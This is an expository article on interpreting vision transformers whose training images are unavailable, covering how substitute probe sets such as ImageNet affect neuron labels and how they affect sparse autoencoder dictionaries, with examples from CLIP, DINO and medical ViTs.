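# Interpreting vision transformers whose pre-training data is unavailable

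## What interpretability methods need images for, and how training data comes to be missing

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares and processes them much as a language model processes words. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the internal parts of such a network respond to and how they combine to produce its output. They usually do this by running images through the network and observing what happens inside. Many of their methods were developed on models trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, so suitable images were readily available. But many of the ViTs now in use were trained on images that their developers never released, later withdrew or keep confidential. Anyone who downloads one of these models gets its weights, the numbers set during training, but has to find images elsewhere.

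### One image through the network

The standard vision transformer, introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, uses a design taken almost unchanged from language processing. Their Base model cuts a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns these into a vector called a token, which in the Base model also happens to have 768 entries. The model adds a learned position embedding to each token because the patch alone doesn't show where in the picture it came from. It also puts an extra token at the front of the sequence, the CLS token (for "classification"), which starts out the same for every image. So 197 tokens enter the first of twelve layers.

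Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the attention part, twelve heads work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from every token, all of them short vectors. For each token, the head compares the query with the keys of all 197 tokens, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. This is how information from a patch on the cat's ear reaches a patch on its paw, or the CLS token. The feed-forward part processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 768. People usually call those 3,072 intermediate numbers the neurons of a ViT.

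Neither part overwrites a token. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

Here $z_\ell$ is the sequence of tokens after layer $\ell$, LN is a normalisation that rescales each token, MSA is the attention part with all its heads, and MLP is the feed-forward part. The running sum for a token is its residual stream. At the end, the CLS token's stream equals its starting value plus twenty-four additions, two from each layer, so an analyst can ask how far any one of them pushed the output in a given direction. The model normalises the final CLS vector once more to produce its summary of the image. In an ImageNet classifier, a last linear layer turns this summary into 1,000 scores, one for each class, and ideally the highest score is for "tabby cat".

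Other ViTs end differently. OpenAI's CLIP compares the image's summary vector with vectors that a second network computes from captions. Meta's DINO models learn from images without captions or labels, so the vectors they produce aren't matched to any words.

### Features and circuits

A feature is a neuron, or a direction in activation space, that responds to some property of the input. For example, Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* describes a neuron in layer 5 of TinyCLIP, a small CLIP-type model, that activates strongly for legs and whose activity appears to correlate with that of a foot neuron in layer 6. Directions matter as well as neurons because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an open-source toolkit for this kind of work, attributes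 this to networks representing more features than they have neurons.

A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. Joseph found part of one while studying how a ViT chooses between "tabby cat" and "Border collie". Head 4 of layer 11 gathers information from patches on the cat's ears and face and passes it to the CLS token. Joseph tested this head with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Patching the head's output at the CLS token changed the model's answer from tabby cat to Border collie. The full circuit would also include whatever lets the head detect ears and faces. Joseph left open what that is, and whether the head does the same job on other pictures of cats and dogs.

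### Four jobs for a set of images

Analysts usually find out what a feature responds to by looking at images that activate it. They run a large collection of images, called the probe set, through the model, record the feature's activation on each image, and inspect the few that activate it most, called its exemplars. ImageNet, for example, provides about 1.3 million candidates. The search can only return images from the probe set, so if the set contains no legs, a neuron that responds to legs would get some other description, or none.

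Images are also needed to train linear probes and sparse autoencoders. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property from the model's activations, and a sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary of features. Both need many examples. For the Base version of CLIP, Joseph and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 49,152 features to vectors of 768 numbers, using one pass through ImageNet. With patches 32 pixels wide, each image gives 50 tokens, so a pass over every token in the dataset yields roughly 64 million vectors.

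Interventions need images too. Activation patching needs a contrast pair, two inputs that differ in the property under study and as little else as possible. ImageNet's class labels make it easy to pair a cat with a dog, but two photographs from different classes usually differ in much besides the animal. Ablation measures a component's effect by replacing its output, often with its average output over a set of images. Convolutional networks with batch normalisation store a partial record of such averages, the mean and variance of their activations during training, which DeepInversion uses to make synthetic images more natural. ViTs lack batch normalisation, so their weights contain no ready-made summary of their training activations, and *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues, 2024) points out that this technique is therefore no help with them.

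Finally, researchers have to name what these methods find. A language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but a vision model has no equivalent. Joseph gives the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". ImageNet's thousand classes can serve as a rough dictionary. Joseph fed the vector of every patch, instead of the CLS vector alone, into a model's ImageNet classifier. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the classifier labelled the cat's patches as cat and the toilet's as toilet. In another photograph, it labelled children as "abaya", a kind of robe, which Joseph considers one consequence of having only a thousand classes to cover every visual concept.

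For an ImageNet classifier, ImageNet serves all of these purposes and is also the training data, so nobody has to ask whether the images suit the model. Joseph and colleagues also used ImageNet to fit the Prisma toolkit's dictionaries for the original DINO and for CLIP. DINO learned from ImageNet's images without their labels, but CLIP learned from other data, so the ImageNet images are a substitute for what it was trained on.

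### How training data comes to be missing

Vision transformers have been trained on unreleased data since the original ViT. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained some of their models on the public ImageNet-21k and others on JFT-300M, a Google in-house collection of 303 million images. JFT-300M gave better results, with the Large model reaching 87.76% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 85.30% after training on ImageNet-21k.

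CLIP is the best-known case. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for texts that contained any of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query so that no subject would dominate. The query list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. According to OpenAI's *Model Card*, a large portion of the data came from the company's own web crawl, and OpenAI "will not be releasing the dataset". The weights, however, are public, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face counted more than 23 million downloads of one version in a single month.

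*Franca* (Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues, 2025) compared the openness of well-known vision models and listed the training data of CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2 as not public. It also distinguished between data that is public and data that anyone can download. It classed the data of MetaCLIP, an attempt to rebuild CLIP's collection by following the original recipe, as public but not downloadable.

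Developers who withhold their training data may still describe it in detail. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They used an earlier model, DINOv2, to group the images by content, then sampled evenly across the groups, which left 1,689 million. They added images similar to those in chosen datasets, along with several complete public datasets. Batches containing only ImageNet-1k images made up 10% of training. Meta released the models but not the Instagram images, so an analyst of DINOv3 has a known part of the training data but lacks most of it. *DINOv2* (2023) describes a looser link to ImageNet that covers most of the training data. The model's developers collected 142 million images by searching a large web crawl for images similar to those in curated datasets, including ImageNet-22k. Much of DINOv2's missing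 data therefore resembles ImageNet photographs by design. Nothing in CLIP's training recipe ensures this resemblance.

Data can also disappear after release. The datasheet for *LAION-5B* presents the dataset as an open alternative to OpenAI's private one, and the OpenCLIP project used LAION's data to train public counterparts of CLIP. LAION (2023), the non-profit behind the dataset, took its datasets down on 19 December 2023 after David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 links in LAION-5B to suspected images of child sexual abuse. It released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) had compared its records with lists from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, along with tens of millions of other entries that its filters marked as suspicious. About 5.5 billion pairs remain, all from the original, and downloading the English part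 requires logging in and sharing contact details with LAION.

So the loss was partial and lasted about eight months. Images continue to disappear less noticeably, because LAION's datasets contain only links and captions. An analyst who follows the links today gets whatever those addresses now return. The analyst can use digital fingerprints that LAION computed from the images in early 2023 to detect changed files, but not to recover missing ones.

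Medical models are missing their training data because the images come from patients. Zhou and colleagues at Moorfields Eye Hospital built RETFound, a model for photographs and scans of the retina. According to their paper, *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, it uses a Large ViT with 24 layers, trained to fill in the hidden parts of an image. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model* describes RETFound's 900,000 colour photographs as "largely not publicly available", and *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* traces about 90% of them to a single dataset, MEH-MIDAS. ImageNet is a poor substitute for these photographs, but RETFound-Green, a smaller related model, was trained on 75,000 public photographs of retinas.

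Models for tissue slides show the same split. The survey *A new era in computational pathology* lists UNI, a Large ViT trained on a proprietary set of more than 100 million image tiles, partly from two Boston hospitals. It also lists Phikon, which was trained on the public Cancer Genome Atlas. Someone who plans to study UNI with substitute slides could first test the method on Phikon, whose real training images are available for comparison.

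In the last case, the training data isn't lost, but the images are still of little use. Some ViTs were trained on fractals or other images that a program generates from a formula, so anyone with the formula and its settings can reproduce the training set exactly. But an exemplar from that set shows a tangle of curves, and no list of class names has a word for what a feature detects.

### Which questions need the original images

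People can easily confuse three questions about a model: what it computes, what its developers trained it on, and how it will behave on the images it is given in use.

The weights determine what a model computes, so anyone who has them can calculate every activation and the output for any image without the training data. The difficulty is choosing which images to try. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so no one can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the training images would have been a sensible choice. Some statements that seem to be about the weights alone also depend on a set of images. "This neuron responds to legs" generally means that legs activated it most among the images someone examined. Similarly, the effect of replacing a head's output with its average depends on which images are averaged over.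 Only a sample from the pre-training distribution will give the average over that distribution exactly, and the average over ImageNet is a different quantity.

Of the three tasks, only finding out what the developers trained a model on needs the original data in principle, or at least reliable records of it. The weights can offer hints. Kazemi and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted the image until CLIP's vector for it matched the vector for a text prompt. For "a successful student in university", a second CLIP model classified 98% of the resulting images as showing a man. Some harmless prompts, such as "a beautiful landscape", produced sexually explicit images, and so did the names of female celebrities. For the celebrity names, the rate of explicit images was much lower with a model trained on LAION's two-billion-pair set, and rose again with one trained on LAION-400M, where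 other researchers had already found explicit material. This is decent evidence that the method can detect some effects of a training set's content, but the results fall well short of an inventory of OpenAI's 400 million pairs. A prompt that yields an explicit image does not show how many such images the set held, or whether any of them had that caption. Kazemi and colleagues add that biases in the images CLIP generates may not appear in its ordinary uses.

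Learning how a model will behave in use requires images from that use. OpenAI's model card advises against even a constrained image search unless the model has been thoroughly tested in the intended domain on a fixed list of classes. The original training set would not replace such a test. A clinic that wants to know whether RETFound works on photographs from its camera would have to test it on some of them, even if it had the whole Moorfields archive.

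An analysis is data-free if it uses no image dataset, whether the original training data or a substitute. It may use tools that other people trained on data, such as an image generator or a text encoder, and it may use images it generates itself. The work of Kazemi and colleagues qualifies because they started from noise and used CLIP's text encoder as a guide. Generating images with a diffusion model, which turns noise into images, also qualifies, although the photographs the model was trained on shape what it can generate. Fitting a dictionary to CLIP on ImageNet does not qualify because it still needs an image dataset, even though it doesn't need CLIP's training data.

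## How the choice of substitute images changes an explanation

Analysts who lack a model's training images often use a substitute probe set, most commonly ImageNet. A feature can then look dead because nothing in the probe set activates it. Analysts can also give a feature too narrow a name because the probe set contains only some of the things that activate it.

### Missing triggers and narrow names

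Suppose a feature responds only to one company's logo, and the logo appears in one image per million. A random sample of $n$ images contains it at least once with probability

$$P = 1-(1-10^{-6})^n \approx 1-e^{-n/1{,}000{,}000}.$$

If a logo appears in one of every million images, the chance that ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images contains at least one copy is about 5%. For the training set of 1.28 million images, the chance is about 72%, but an analyst would find only one or two copies on average, too few to show what they have in common. At the same rate, CLIP's 400 million training pairs would include about 400 copies.

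The calculation assumes that the logo is as common in the substitute images as in the training data. A logo designed in 2015 can't appear in ImageNet because the photographs are older, and adding more photographs from the same years wouldn't produce any examples of it.

A missing trigger may also be hard to notice. A sparse autoencoder feature may never activate, which at least looks suspicious. But ranking images by a neuron's activation always produces a top nine, even if all nine barely activate it. Without a real example for comparison, the analyst may not realise that the activations are low, and may find something the nine images happen to share.

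A name that is too narrow is even harder to notice. Suppose a feature responds to both red objects and printed words, but the probe set contains only nature photographs with no writing in them. The top images show tomatoes, poppies and ladybirds, so the analyst calls it a "red" feature. New photographs from the same collection seem to confirm the name, because red things activate the feature and other things don't. The mistake shows up when someone gives the model a page of a black-and-white newspaper and the feature activates strongly.

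In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) studied a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a convolutional network, not a ViT. They made 495,000 images of colour names, each written in a colour other than the one it names, on a background of a third colour. Some neurons responded to the same colour whether it was named by the word, used for the letters or used for the background. On photographs without writing, such a neuron would look like an ordinary colour detector.

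The same problem is well known in language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. The neurons the researchers examined showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across four text collections.

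The patterns were mostly real. Two annotators both found a pattern in 20 of 25 lists of the sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 4 of 29 lists of random sentences. But they also both found a pattern in 27 of 33 lists for random directions in BERT's activation space, so a clear pattern is poor evidence that a neuron has a single meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by geometry. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction within one collection tend to resemble each other.

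They advised testing an interpretation on several datasets. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) attribute the illusion partly to the researchers looking only at highly activating inputs, which using more datasets would not fix by itself. A stricter test keeps the supposed meaning fixed and changes everything else. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) does this for a language model by checking whether features whose labels describe content still activate when the same sentence is in Serbian, in either of its two alphabets.

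### One classifier, two datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of image choice by explaining the same model with two different sets of images, called probe sets. The model was ResNet18, a small convolutional network trained on the public Places365 dataset to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The probe sets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103, both labelled for objects and their parts. They applied three explanation methods with each set.

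One baseline method predicts the model's answer from the list of objects in the image, fitting a weight for each object and favouring explanations that use few of them. When the substitute images came from ADE20k, the main objects behind the answer "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With images from Pascal, they were plaything and road. The answer "cornfield" depended on field, plant, sky and streetlight according to ADE20k, and on tire, sky, dog, water and signboard according to Pascal. Some explanations were more stable. For bedrooms, "bed" came first with both datasets.

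NetDissect labels a single neuron by comparing the parts of each image where the neuron is most active with the parts that people have outlined as, say, a horse. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two cover, and anything above 0.04 counts as a match. Of the 123 neurons that matched something in both datasets, 60 had very different labels according to the paper's main text and 69 according to its appendix, so about half kept the same or a similar label. Neuron 9 went from "plant" to "potted plant", but neuron 239 went from "pool table" to "horse".

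Neuron 239 may respond to both concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for this and found that only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the threshold for both of their labels. They concluded that neurons with several meanings do not explain the disagreement. But the check can miss such neurons, because the score also depends on how common an object is. If a neuron is active over 1% of a dataset's total image area and horses cover 0.02%, its score for "horse" can't exceed 0.02, even if it responds to every horse.

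The third method, TCAV, looks for a direction in activation space that represents a chosen concept. The analyst trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of images that show the concept from those of other images, and takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary (*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, 2025). Ramaswamy and colleagues did this for 32 concepts in each dataset. The directions worked well on their own datasets, with average scores of 92.0 for ADE20k and 88.1 for Pascal on a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. But the two datasets' directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, and the similarity for "rock" was slightly negative.

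That number probably overstates the disagreement. Many different directions can separate the same two groups of images, so even two halves of ADE20k might give rather different directions for "rock". The comparison doesn't include a control like this, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from changing the dataset.

The datasets differ a lot. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, which may be why the explanation for cornfields included "dog". Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. The lists of labels differ too, so the experiment changed both the images and the labels available to describe them.

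Ramaswamy and colleagues also devised a test that could help analysts without the training data choose between substitutes, since it needs only the model and the candidate probe sets. They replaced the model's last layer with a new one, trained on the probe set to reproduce the original model's answers. The original layer would score 100%, so any shortfall shows how much the probe images leave undetermined. The new layer agreed with the original model on 63.7% of images with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k. Pascal is about half the size of ADE20k, which may account for some of the gap. For a bird classifier and a probe set of similar bird photographs, agreement was 89.3%.

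The researchers recommend a probe set that resembles the training data. An analyst can follow this advice approximately for DINOv2, but less easily for CLIP. The experiment covered one small convolutional network, so it shows that the effect can be large but doesn't measure its size in a ViT.

### Evidence from vision transformers

The closest work on ViTs compares different samples of images from the same source. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) tested how labels for the same neurons changed across repeated samples from one probe set. It used NetDissect and CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to find the word that best fits the images that activate a neuron. For a Base ViT, a neuron's most frequent label came up in 91.3% of runs with NetDissect but only 51.2% with CLIP-Dissect. With CLIP-Dissect, it took about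 six different labels per neuron to cover 90% of the runs.

Some labels change even when the images come from the same source, so anyone comparing two probe sets should first measure this variation. Using more images can help. When Yan and colleagues increased the probe set for a convolutional network from 100 to 50,000 images, one neuron's label varied among "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and it was "signage" at the largest size.

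Studies of ViTs usually rely on one probe set. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label neurons in a supervised ViT, DINOv2, CLIP and MAE (a model trained to fill in hidden parts of images). For all four, they used the same 113,305 images, from ImageNet's validation set and Broden, a collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal. In every model, early layers had many neurons for colours, and later layers had more for objects, animals and plants. The general trend is fairly convincing, at least for ordinary photographs, because it appears in four models trained in such different ways.

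Another result from Dorszewski and colleagues is more doubtful. They trained three of the ViTs further to classify microscope images of blood cells, then labelled the neurons again with the same photographs. Labels for colours and textures became more common, while those for objects and activities became rarer. They interpret this as a shift towards concepts that matter for the new task, and they may be right. But ImageNet has no class for blood cells, and Broden consists of scenes, objects, surfaces and textures, so a neuron that had learned to detect one type of cell could hardly get a better label than "purple" or "dotted". Labelling the neurons again with blood-cell images would show whether some of those with colour and texture labels actually detect types of cell.

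### Are foundation models harder to interpret?

The choice of images also matters for a large comparison of ViTs. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to interpret features from two supervised ViTs and four foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt to many tasks). Of more than 15,000 responses, they analysed about 13,400, from the 377 participants who passed their checks.

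For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image made to activate it, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps of where it was active in them. Some participants then clicked on a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In this task, chance performance scores 50 and the best possible score is 100. Others described the feature in their own words, and the researchers measured how similar their descriptions were to each other. Because heatmaps are only estimates, the researchers also scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method.

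| Model | Clicking score | Clicking score, second heatmap method | Similarity of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT, Base | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.519 |
| Supervised ViT, Small | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.433 |

All four foundation models, which are Base-sized, did worse than the supervised Base model on both tasks. With the second heatmap method, however, the supervised model's lead over DINOv3 in the clicking task shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. SigLIP and DINOv2 trailed the supervised model much more clearly.

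Colin and colleagues used ImageNet at nearly every step of the study. They fitted the sparse autoencoders that supplied the features on its training images. They also trained a classifier for ImageNet's classes on top of each model, then chose the three features that mattered most to the classifier on each of 559 ImageNet photographs. The nine example photographs probably came from ImageNet too, though they do not give a separate source for them. The supervised models came from the timm software library, whose supervised ViTs were normally trained on ImageNet's photographs and labels.

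Using ImageNet images could favour the supervised models. If CLIP has a feature for internet memes, participants would probably never see it, because it would rarely activate on ImageNet and would matter little for telling dog breeds apart. If the feature also responded to some kind of ImageNet photograph, participants would see only that part of its behaviour, which might make little sense by itself.

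But a poor match with ImageNet can't easily explain how the foundation models ranked. DINOv2's developers selected training images that resemble ImageNet's and CLIP's did not, yet DINOv2 scored almost nine points lower than CLIP in the clicking task. The autoencoders also didn't fit the foundation models worse than the supervised ones. SigLIP's autoencoder captured about 90% of the variation in the activations, compared with 72% for the supervised Base model. A narrow probe set can also make a feature look clearer than it is, as with BERT's neuron 221, so other images might widen the gap.

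Colin and colleagues acknowledge that training data may affect interpretability and that they did not study its effect. Their result is good evidence about how easily people can interpret these models' features on ImageNet photographs. To find out how much of the gap depends on ImageNet, someone would have to repeat the study with images from elsewhere, and also use such images to fit the autoencoders and choose the features.

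### When substitute images are enough

Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that explanations of the kind they studied apply only to images from the same distribution as the probe set. Step by step, the argument is:

1. An analyst who names a feature by this kind of method relies only on the probe images, their labels and the activations they produce.
2. Two different features can respond identically to every probe image and differently to other images.
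3. The analyst then has no reason to choose the description of one feature over that of the other.
4. The chosen description is therefore justified for images like those in the probe set, and for no others.

A feature that responds to red and one that responds to red or words can't be told apart using photographs that contain no words. In a medical example from Yan and colleagues, a neuron that seems to detect lung opacity in X-rays really responds to markings used by a particular hospital. If the markings and the opacity always occur together in the probe set, both descriptions fit the neuron's responses.

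The first and third steps hold only if the analyst uses nothing but the probe images. An analyst can also examine the weights, or make images that contain words but nothing red. Someone who knows that some CLIP neurons respond to both a colour and its name has a reason to try such images. An explanation may also hold outside the probe distribution, since about half of the neurons in the scene classifier kept similar labels when the dataset changed. A label still needs a further test before anyone relies on it for a different kind of image.

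Within the probe distribution, there is a guarantee. Yan and colleagues proved that if the probe images are an independent random sample from some distribution, a label's measured fit will be close to its true fit over that distribution. If fit means the share of images on which the neuron and the label agree, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error for every one of $|C|$ candidate labels is at most

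$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 50,000 images, 20,000 candidate labels and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is about 0.012. However, this measure barely distinguishes between rare concepts, because two concepts that are both nearly always absent agree on nearly every image. A common alternative is AUROC, the chance that an image with the concept activates the neuron more than an image without it. For a concept found in one image per thousand, the corresponding bound is about 0.37, which is too large to be useful when guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect match scores 1.

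The proof doesn't require the distribution to be the one the model was trained on, so a clinic that uses RETFound could take a random sample of its own photographs as the probe set. The clinic would need a new sample if it changed its camera or began to see different patients. The sample might also miss rare conditions. If a condition appears in one photograph per thousand, a sample of 500 has only about a 39% chance of including it.

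Substitute images are also enough to show that a feature responds to something, so photographs of legs from any source can show that legs activate a neuron. To claim that only legs activate it, an analyst has to rule out every other kind of image the model might receive. The clinic can limit that search to the images its camera produces. A developer who releases a model publicly can't limit it in this way, because there is no definite set of future images to sample from.

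## Sparse autoencoders trained on substitute images

A sparse autoencoder learns its features from the activations that its training images produce. If those images never contain writing, the autoencoder may end up with no feature for writing, and running pages of text through it after training won't add one. This problem doesn't arise with neurons, which are part of the model whichever images an analyst uses. An analyst who misnames a neuron because of unsuitable probe images can correct the name later with better ones.

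### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder handles one activation vector at a time, such as the residual stream of a single token. In a common version, called TopK, it turns the vector $x$ into a list of feature activations $z$ and then into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$$

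The encoder subtracts $b$, a learned vector that usually lies near the average activation, and multiplies the result by the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, which has one row per feature, to give each feature a score. The sparsity rule keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in the model's activation space. The reconstruction is the sum of the columns for the $k$ remaining features, each multiplied by its score, plus $b$. Training adjusts the matrices and $b$ to minimize the average loss $L$. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used $k = 32$ for dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features.

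An older design has no fixed $k$, so the number of active features varies between vectors. It sets negative scores to zero, an operation called ReLU, and the training loss includes a penalty on the sum of the resulting scores.

In both designs, some features may stop activating during training and then receive no more updates. The TopK autoencoder in *TEVI* (2026), a method for editing CLIP's image vectors, has a second loss term that trains these dead features to reconstruct the error the active ones leave.

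For a ViT, the analyst must also choose which tokens to use. The CLS token gives one vector per image, so the features describe the whole image. Patch tokens give many vectors per image, so they show where in the image a feature is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trained PatchSAE, a ReLU autoencoder with 49,152 features, on all 197 tokens from a Base version of CLIP. To get one number per feature for a whole image, the paper counts the patches where the feature's activation exceeds a threshold. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) takes the highest activation on any patch instead.

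Counting patch tokens can make a training set look larger than it is. For example, a million photographs of animals produce 197 million vectors, but none of those vectors represent writing.

### Why a missing direction stays missing

The loss shows why training can't supply what the images lack. If feature $j$ is active on a vector, the gradient for its decoder column $d_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_j} = -2\,z_j\,(x-\hat{x}),$$

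so each training step moves the column towards the current error, $x-\hat{x}$. Suppose $u$ is a direction in which the activations have the same value on every substitute image. The vector $b$ can absorb that constant value. After that, the error has a part along $u$ only if the columns themselves contribute one, left over from their random starting values, and further training removes it. The extra loss term for dead features is no help, since it trains them on the same error.

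The gradient for each encoder row is a multiple of $x-b$, which has no component along $u$, so under plain gradient descent the row keeps its random initial component along $u$. On the original images, which do vary along $u$, a feature may therefore switch on or off for reasons unrelated to its name.

An example shows how misleading the reconstruction error can be. Suppose a model's activations vary in only two directions. The activation along the first is 4 when an image shows an animal and 0 otherwise. The activation along the second is 3 when an image contains writing and 0 otherwise. Half of the substitute images show an animal and none contains writing. Half of the original images show an animal and, independently, half contain writing.

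A dictionary with a single feature along the animal direction reconstructs every substitute activation perfectly, so an analyst who has only the substitute images will measure an error of zero. On the original images, the dictionary fails to reconstruct the writing, which produces a squared error of 9 on half of them, or 4.5 on average. The average squared length of the original activations is 8 + 4.5 = 12.5, so the dictionary loses 36% of it.

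The same problem can arise when the property is rare in the substitute images rather than absent. If one substitute image in a hundred contained writing, ignoring writing would add 0.09 to the average error, about 1% of the total to be reconstructed. In a real model, the dictionary has too few features for the thousands of directions it could represent, and training may well use them for other directions. The dictionary would then reconstruct 99% of the substitute activations by this measure but still miss 36% of the original ones.

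Analysts can sometimes choose or alter the images so that a direction varies. *IRIS* (2026), a study of how vision transformers respond to the orientation of lines, tests models on striped patterns but trains its dictionaries on 256 ordinary photographs, because these match what the models normally process. It first rotates each photograph by a random angle, because some orientations are more common than others in natural photographs.

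### LAION and ImageNet dictionaries for CLIP

The natural comparison for CLIP is between a dictionary trained on ImageNet and one trained on images like those in the model's pre-training data. *CLIP-Scope?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, announced eight TopK autoencoders for eight layers of a vision transformer. Each has 65,536 features and was trained on 1.2 billion token vectors from LAION images. These images come from the pre-training distribution of the public CLIP models that OpenCLIP trained on LAION. For OpenAI's CLIP they would still be substitutes, though probably closer to the pre-training data than ImageNet's photographs are.

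In the preliminary analysis, layer 20 appeared to have the features with the clearest single meanings, and its features activated most often on LAION images. Patches near the edge of the picture were easier to reconstruct than central ones, presumably because the main objects are usually in the middle. The post explicitly does not claim a high degree of rigour for these findings.

Even matched images may miss rare things. At 257 tokens per image, 1.2 billion vectors come from about 4.7 million images. A logo that appears in one image per million would be in about five of those images, and perhaps a few dozen vectors.

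Lim and colleagues trained PatchSAE on OpenAI's CLIP, using ImageNet in place of CLIP's unavailable pre-training data. They used about 2.6 million samples, roughly two passes through the dataset. They found features for colours, objects and particular classes, and one that detects the word "milk". Other features respond to both a word and a picture of the same thing, such as "tooth" or "Christmas". Photographs chosen for a thousand object classes evidently contain enough printed words to train such features, so an analyst shouldn't assume that ImageNet lacks something just because it has no label for it.

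Many of PatchSAE's features activate rarely and weakly, and many of these were uninterpretable. Some might represent things that rarely appear in ImageNet, but they might equally be artifacts of a dictionary with 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions.

Lim and colleagues also replaced the activations in the layer they studied with PatchSAE's reconstructions. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.25% to 64.82%, so the dictionary loses something useful even on the kind of images it was trained on. But CLIP's training loss, which measures how well images match their texts, improved from 1.962 to 1.885. The dictionary may discard parts of the activations that vary little across ImageNet and worsen the loss there. With a related autoencoder that had no sparsity penalty, the loss hardly changed (1.926 with the reconstruction and 1.927 without), which fits this explanation.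 If it is right, an apparent improvement on ImageNet could hide that the dictionary discards information that matters for other images.

Comparing the LAION and ImageNet dictionaries does not isolate the effect of the training images, because the dictionaries also differ in sparsity rule, number of features, layers and number of images, and the two projects measured different things. A fair test would use one CLIP model with known training data, and train one dictionary on that data and another on ImageNet, with the same settings and number of images. It would then evaluate both dictionaries on new images from each source. The CLIP models that *TEVI* trained from scratch on CC12M, a public collection of image-text pairs, would be suitable.

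### How well ImageNet dictionaries transfer

Lim and colleagues examined what PatchSAE's features respond to in four other datasets of flowers, pets, food and general objects. A "Christmas" feature responded to Christmas objects and styles. A feature for hockey and skating barely activated on the flowers and pets. Among the food photographs, it activated on one with a hockey game in the background and another with a game character on roller skates. These examples are encouraging, but the researchers didn't measure how often features keep their meaning. The test also covers only features already in the dictionary, so it can't show which ones are missing.

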